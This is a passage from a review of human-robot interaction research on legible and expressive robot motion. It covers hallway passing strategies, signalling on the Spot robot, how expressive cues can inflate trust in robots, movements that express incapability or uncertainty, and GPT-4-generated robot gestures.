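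A different difficulty in hallways is deciding what counts as the goal. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while a wheeled robot came the other way. The robot used five strategies in turn. One made its destination legible, as in the 2013 formalism. Another signalled which side the robot would pass on, with the side chosen at random beforehand. Two more also signalled a side but adapted it to the person's movement, and the last had no legibility term.

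Making the destination legible worked worst. On a nine-point scale, people rated the competence of the robot that did this at 4.62, against 5.66 and 5.75 for the two adaptive strategies. A person in a hallway can already see that the robot is going to the other end. They need to know whether to step left or right, and they can't work that out from a robot that shows its destination by driving straight down the middle.

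Goyal and colleagues also measured how early the person and the robot were on course to pass each other comfortably, in seconds before their closest approach. This was 1.63 seconds with the better adaptive strategy and 0.08 seconds with the legible destination, which was no better than having no legibility term. Yet people's ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell the robot's goal did not differ significantly across the five strategies.

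Smoother encounters do not prove that people read the robot better, because the timing measure depends on both parties' movements. The adaptive robots did more of the avoiding, so some of the improvement may have come from the robot getting out of the way. The strategy that chose a side at random is more informative because it could not adapt to the person. Encounters still resolved 1.22 seconds ahead with this strategy, compared with 0.28 seconds without a legibility term, which suggests that committing early to a side itself helps.

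Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the costs in the goal formula by a number λ, which pulls the probabilities closer together. In their worked example, a λ of 2 lowers the halfway probability of B from 0.61 to 0.55 on the straight path and from 0.76 to 0.64 on the bent one, so a distracted observer needs a bigger swing to become equally confident. The robot in the hallway did not adjust λ to the person it met. Even so, distracted people and the robot were on course to pass comfortably 2.35 seconds in advance with the better adaptive strategy, compared with 0.81 seconds with no legibility term. The distracted people's ratings of the robots did not differ significantly.

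## Later tests of expressive movement, and what it tells people about a robot's abilities

A robot can show people where it is about to go by leaning that way, flashing a light or telling them. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, who cite the 2011 paper, compared these methods on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. They showed 210 people recruited online ten clips each, about ten seconds long, of Spot at a crosswalk, passing a pedestrian, turning or starting to move. After each clip, people chose what the robot would do next from six options, then rated their confidence in their answer and their trust in the robot from 1 to 7.

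| Signal | How Spot signalled a left turn | Correct predictions, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gave no signal | 14% |
| Body movement | Leaned, twisted or moved its arm to the left | 44% |
| Lights | Lit a directional light | 58% |
| Speech | Spoke the words "turning left" | 82% |
| Text | Displayed the same words | 88% |

Someone choosing at random would be right about 17% of the time, so people who saw no signal did no better than guessing. Body movement tripled their accuracy. Takayama and colleagues looked for this kind of gain in 2011 and did not find it.

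Speech and text did best, but they stated the answer, so their scores mostly reflect people's ability to hear and read. Text also had an advantage in the clips because the team enlarged the robot's display to make it visible. Words would help less in a noisy street, or if someone stood behind the robot or read another language. Adding body movement to an explicit signal did not make people more accurate.

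### Why confidence fell

Body movement lowered people's confidence from about 4.7 to 4.2, whereas showing forethought had raised it in the 2011 study. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people found the movements informative but not reliable.

The two experiments also differed in ways that could explain the reversal, though nobody has tested these explanations. The staging in 2011 probably made some of the tasks easy to guess, so a robot that looked at the door handle confirmed what viewers already suspected. Spot's surroundings offered few clues. A viewer who assumed that it would keep going straight might feel fairly confident until it crouched, which was one of its signals for giving way. Each viewer in 2011 also saw only one version of the PR2, while Cohen's viewers saw a mixture of signals. A lean may seem vague to someone who has just watched a clip of the robot announcing its turn.

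The fall in confidence was arguably an improvement. Without a signal, people rated their confidence above the middle of the scale but got only about one answer in seven right. With body movement, they were right three times as often and slightly less confident, so on average their confidence matched their performance better. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between signals.

### When an expressive robot seems abler than it is

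People use a robot's movements to judge both what it can do and what it will do next. Transparency, the extent to which people can tell a robot's intentions, state and limits from what it shows them, covers both judgements. A cue could improve one and worsen the other.

In the 2011 study, averaged over successes and failures, the PR2's "smart" score rose about as much when it reacted to the outcome as when it completed the task. But lifting its torso after a success does not make a robot better at opening doors. If people mistake expressiveness for ability, they may rely on a robot for work it cannot do.

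Some of what viewers inferred may have been reasonable. A working robot that slumps after failing to open a door has presumably detected the failure, and a robot that detects its failures is more capable than one that doesn't. Viewers would be mistaken to assume that it is also stronger or sees better.

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers fairly direct evidence that people give an expressive robot too much credit. In the study, 80 students took turns with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that held the key to a code. A hidden operator controlled the dog, which either found useful cubes or made frequent mistakes. On the student's turns, the dog either stayed away or followed closely and responded to what the student found, doing a "happy dance" if the cube was useful and shaking and lowering its head if it wasn't.

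The team measured cognitive trust, the belief that a robot is reliable and accurate at its task. Students trusted an attentive dog that searched badly about as much as a highly competent one. They trusted an inattentive dog much less when it searched badly. Attentiveness did not improve the dog's searching, and the students had seen the attentive dog fail. The dance and the lowered head resemble Dooley's reactions, but the dog was reacting to the student's results, not its own. The experiment did not test these reactions separately from following and staying close, so either could have produced the trust.

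Animation can also raise trust without improving understanding. In *See What I Mean?*, Ebisu, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked 37 people passing through a university building to steer Cozmo, a small robot with a screen for a face, through a maze. Only the robot could detect the walls, and only the person could see the fire hazards. Cozmo's screen showed eyes or icons, which were animated for one group and still for the other.

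The animated group trusted the robot more, by 7.9 to 6.1 on an 11-point scale, but was hardly any better at working out what the displays meant. On a scale from 0 to 2, icons scored 1.32 when animated and 1.40 when still, and eyes scored 0.89 when animated and 0.84 when still. People's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate significantly with these scores. The samples were small, and the correlation for still eyes was a moderate .49, so there may be some relationship. Even so, it would be risky to rely on these self-ratings to measure how well people understand a robot.

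Viewers made a more specific misreading in the board-game experiment by Tashiro and colleagues, taking a cue for one intention as a sign of general ability. The researchers first asked people to move a piece in a way that showed they wanted their opponent to capture it, and most paused longer before lifting it. The same pause made the robot arm seem more intelligent to live viewers, but it did not make the arm seem significantly more eager to lose its piece.

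People can like an expressive robot without overestimating it. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues had people make omelettes with a humanoid assistant, and found that they preferred an expressive robot to a faster one that made fewer errors. They may have known that the expressive one was clumsier. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that expressions after an error restored some trust on construction-style tasks but did not replace good performance. The share of users willing to try the robot again was 90% after one failure and 63% after two.

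### Promises a robot can keep

In 2024, Takayama published three rules of robot design through the World Economic Forum. The first, which addresses this problem, is to set proper expectations and deliver on them. The others are to remember that robots are there to make life better for people, who need to feel in control of them, and to design for teamwork by fitting the robot's work around what helps the team.

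The first rule is that a robot's design should "only make promises it can keep", because people need to know what a robot can and can't do to plan their work around it. Takayama borrows an example from her colleague Rodney Brooks, a co-inventor of the Roomba vacuum cleaner: "if the robot has eyes, it had better be able to see." The rule also applies to danger, so a robot carrying a heavy load should make it clear that people need to give it more space, even if this makes it less appealing.

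These rules come from professional experience, not an experiment, but they can help judge the 2011 cues. A glance at a door handle implies that the robot has located the handle, and a head-scratch implies that it is working something out. Both cues are accurate only if the robot's software triggers them when the robot is actually in those states, not automatically before every task.

### Showing what a robot cannot do

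A slumping PR2 shows that it has failed, but not why. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) wanted a robot to show what it was trying to do and what was stopping it. They describe the 2011 reactions as designed by hand for each task, and set out to generate their robot's movements automatically.

Suppose a PR2 has grasped a cup that is too heavy to lift. Its gripper can't go any higher, but its elbow can. Kwon and colleagues have the rest of the robot imitate the movement that the gripper would have made, so the elbow strains upward while the gripper stays on the cup. The software looks for the movement ξ that minimises

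Σ_b d(m_b, g) + (1/λ) Σ_t ‖ξ_(t+1) − ξ_t‖²

while the gripper stays where it is and the robot hits nothing. Here g is the gripper's missing movement, from where it got stuck to where it should have gone, and m_b is the movement of body part b, which is the elbow, the shoulder or the base. The second sum penalises jerky motion, and λ sets how much that matters. The function d rewards large movements in the right direction:

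d(m, g) = −‖m‖ ‖g‖ (cos θ)^k

where θ is the angle between the two movements. A higher k makes direction matter more. With k = 1, an elbow that moves 10 centimetres at 60 degrees to the right direction earns as much as one that moves 5 centimetres straight along it. With k = 3, the value in the team's user studies, it earns only as much as 1.25 centimetres of straight movement. This matters because a large movement in the wrong direction is easy to notice and easy to misread.

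Kwon and colleagues tried copying the joint movements of a successful lift, which seems like a simpler method, but the elbow went down.

They tested their method on 120 people with videos of a simulated PR2 failing at five tasks, such as lifting a cup, pushing an immovable shelf and turning a locked door handle. For comparison, other viewers saw the robot repeat the failed action, backing off and returning three times. Of those who saw the new movements, 95% ranked the correct goal first out of four, against 60% of those who saw the repeated failure. The gain was largest for the pushing tasks, whereas a robot reaching for a cup already looks as if it is trying to pick it up.

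People also described the robot's goal in their own words, and those who saw the new movements were significantly more likely to get it right. This measure resembles the keyword match from 2011, but the coders accepted synonyms, which removes one of the main doubts about the earlier scores. The result is good evidence that expressive movement can help people identify a robot's goal more accurately. It doesn't show that straining works better than slumping, because Kwon and colleagues did not compare their movements with hand-animated reactions.

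Viewers were less successful at identifying the cause of the failure. The correct explanation rose from an average rank of 3.0 to 2.0 out of five. The movements helped people rule out a software crash or a flat battery, but they can't show whether the cup is too heavy or the robot is too weak.

People also found the straining robot more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it, although it had failed as completely as the other one. That might be reasonable, since a robot whose failures are easy to understand is easier to help. Kwon and colleagues hoped that people would also become better at predicting what else the robot could not do, but they did not test this. Their method only works when something blocks the gripper's movement, so it can't show that a robot has failed to see an object or doesn't know how to grasp it.

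A robot that can't see clearly may still be able to do the task, but people need to know that it is unsure. Bector and colleagues point out that a robot that performs every action in the same way can look more certain and capable than it is. On this view, plain functional motion can mislead people about a robot's ability, as expressive motion can.

They divide the movement of an arm's gripper into its speed toward the target and its movement around the target. The speed is positive when the gripper approaches, zero when it pauses and negative when it retreats. Movement around the target changes the angle of view without bringing the gripper closer. To express confidence, the arm approaches directly with a single pause. To express curiosity, it looks from side to side as it approaches. To express hesitation, it stops five times and backs away three times, and to express fear, it pulls back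 abruptly and shivers.

Fifty-five people watched animations of all four and chose a label for each. The intended label was the most common choice every time. Forty-seven people chose it for the confident arm, 38 for the fearful one, 34 for the hesitant one and 29 for the curious one. If they had chosen at random among the six options, about nine would have picked each label. But the clips appeared together, so people could match some by elimination. Before seeing any labels, they most often described the hesitant arm as "confused".

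These results show that people can recognise uncertainty when a robot performs it. Because the team set every pause and retreat by hand, the results don't show that a robot can signal when it is actually uncertain. Until the method calculates these movements from the robot's sensor data, a hesitant arm may not mean that the robot is uncertain.

### Producing expressive behaviour

Mahadevan, Chien and colleagues, including Takayama, tried to make expressive movement without animating each behaviour by hand. In *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models* (2024), they used GPT-4, a 2023 language model, to write the code for a robot's gestures. Dooley provided the animations they used as the standard of comparison.

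The system works in stages. Given an instruction such as "acknowledge a person walking by", the language model first describes what a person would do, perhaps make eye contact and nod. It then works out how the robot could do the equivalent with its head, wheels, voice and strip of lights, and finally writes the code. A user can ask for changes in ordinary language. The stages helped with the harder behaviours. When the team asked for code in a single step, all five attempts at asking someone to move out of the way failed, as did all five at following a person. With the stages, five attempts at the first behaviour and three at the second succeeded. A single step did better at showing a recoverable mistake, with five successes against three. Current models might have less need for the stages.

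Mahadevan and colleagues filmed a real robot performing ten behaviours and showed the videos to 30 people in one study and 24 in another. In each study, the versions generated with a user's feedback scored significantly better than Dooley's on at least one question for two behaviours and significantly worse for two others. The team also tested whether any of the versions were equivalent to within half a point and could not show that they were, so the generated behaviours were competitive with an animator's but were not shown to be as good.

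Viewers said how confident they were that they understood the behaviour, how hard it was to understand, and how competent the robot seemed. The first question is close to the measure of sureness used in 2011. Viewers also wrote down what they thought the robot was expressing. These answers could have been scored for accuracy, but Mahadevan and colleagues report no scores. Their claim that the behaviours are easy to understand therefore depends on viewers' own judgement of how well they understood them.

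Apple's researchers kept human animators but tried to define what they were adding. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, built a robotic desk lamp inspired by Pixar's short film *Luxo Jr.* They describe its movement as a choice of the path τ that maximises

F(τ) + γE(τ)

where F is how well the path achieves the task, E is how well it expresses the robot's intention, attention, attitude and emotion, and γ is the weight on expression. If γ is zero, only functional motion remains. The formula is a framework more than a working method, because the team designed and recorded the lamp's movements by hand.

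Twenty-one people from the company watched videos of six tasks, each in a functional and an expressive version. On six scales from 0 to 100, including engagement, intelligence and willingness to use the robot, the expressive lamp averaged 56 and the functional one 29. The reported t value of 19.85 appears to have been calculated as if every rating were independent, the same problem as in the 2011 analysis. Even if each person's 36 ratings of a version counted as one, t would be about 3.3, so the overall preference is still significant.

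The preference was strongest for social tasks, such as playing music and chatting. For practical tasks, such as lighting a photograph, the expressive lamp did not seem significantly more intelligent. This is some evidence against the worry that expressive movement always makes a robot seem more capable than it is, though 21 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Some viewers disliked movements that didn't seem to match what the lamp could do. In one task, someone asked it to reach a note that was too far away. The expressive lamp hesitated, stretched, looked back and shook its head before saying it had failed. One viewer saw "a resilient spirit", but another thought its effort to gain momentum "seems fake". A third objected to the lamp looking at the notes because they thought it had no camera in its head, although it did. A robot can therefore follow Brooks's rule about eyes and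 still look dishonest if people can't tell that it sees.

Hu and colleagues did not test whether viewers could predict what the lamp would do next, but in the photography task, some viewers thought the expressive movements made the lamp less predictable.

### Tests on physical robots

By mid-2018, researchers had tested only some of the animators' principles on robots. Of the 27 articles that Schulz and colleagues reviewed, eight used secondary action, a smaller movement that supports the main one, such as raising the eyebrows while smiling. Only two used anticipation: the 2011 PR2 experiment and a study of Shimon, the marimba player. None tested timing, staging, solid drawing or appeal. These counts are probably too low because the search depended on how databases described each paper. For example, it missed a study of flying robots that used anticipation.

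People met the robot in person in twenty-two of these articles and watched it on video in six, with one article using both. The 2011 experiment alone accounted for about two-thirds of the people who watched videos.

No published experiment appears to have asked people to judge Dooley's 2011 cues on a physical robot in front of them. Mahadevan and colleagues had a real robot perform his later animations, but their viewers saw it on a screen. Manor and colleagues tested something like reaction in person, but they measured trust, not whether students could tell what the robot dog was about to do.

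A more recent study suggests that even simple states can be hard to convey. *ExpressMM* (2026) describes software for expressive robots that move around and handle objects. An engineering class watched one in a live demonstration. The students found it useful and generally thought its behaviour expressive and appropriate, but they were divided on whether they would rely on it and gave mixed ratings to its signals that it was listening or waiting for someone.
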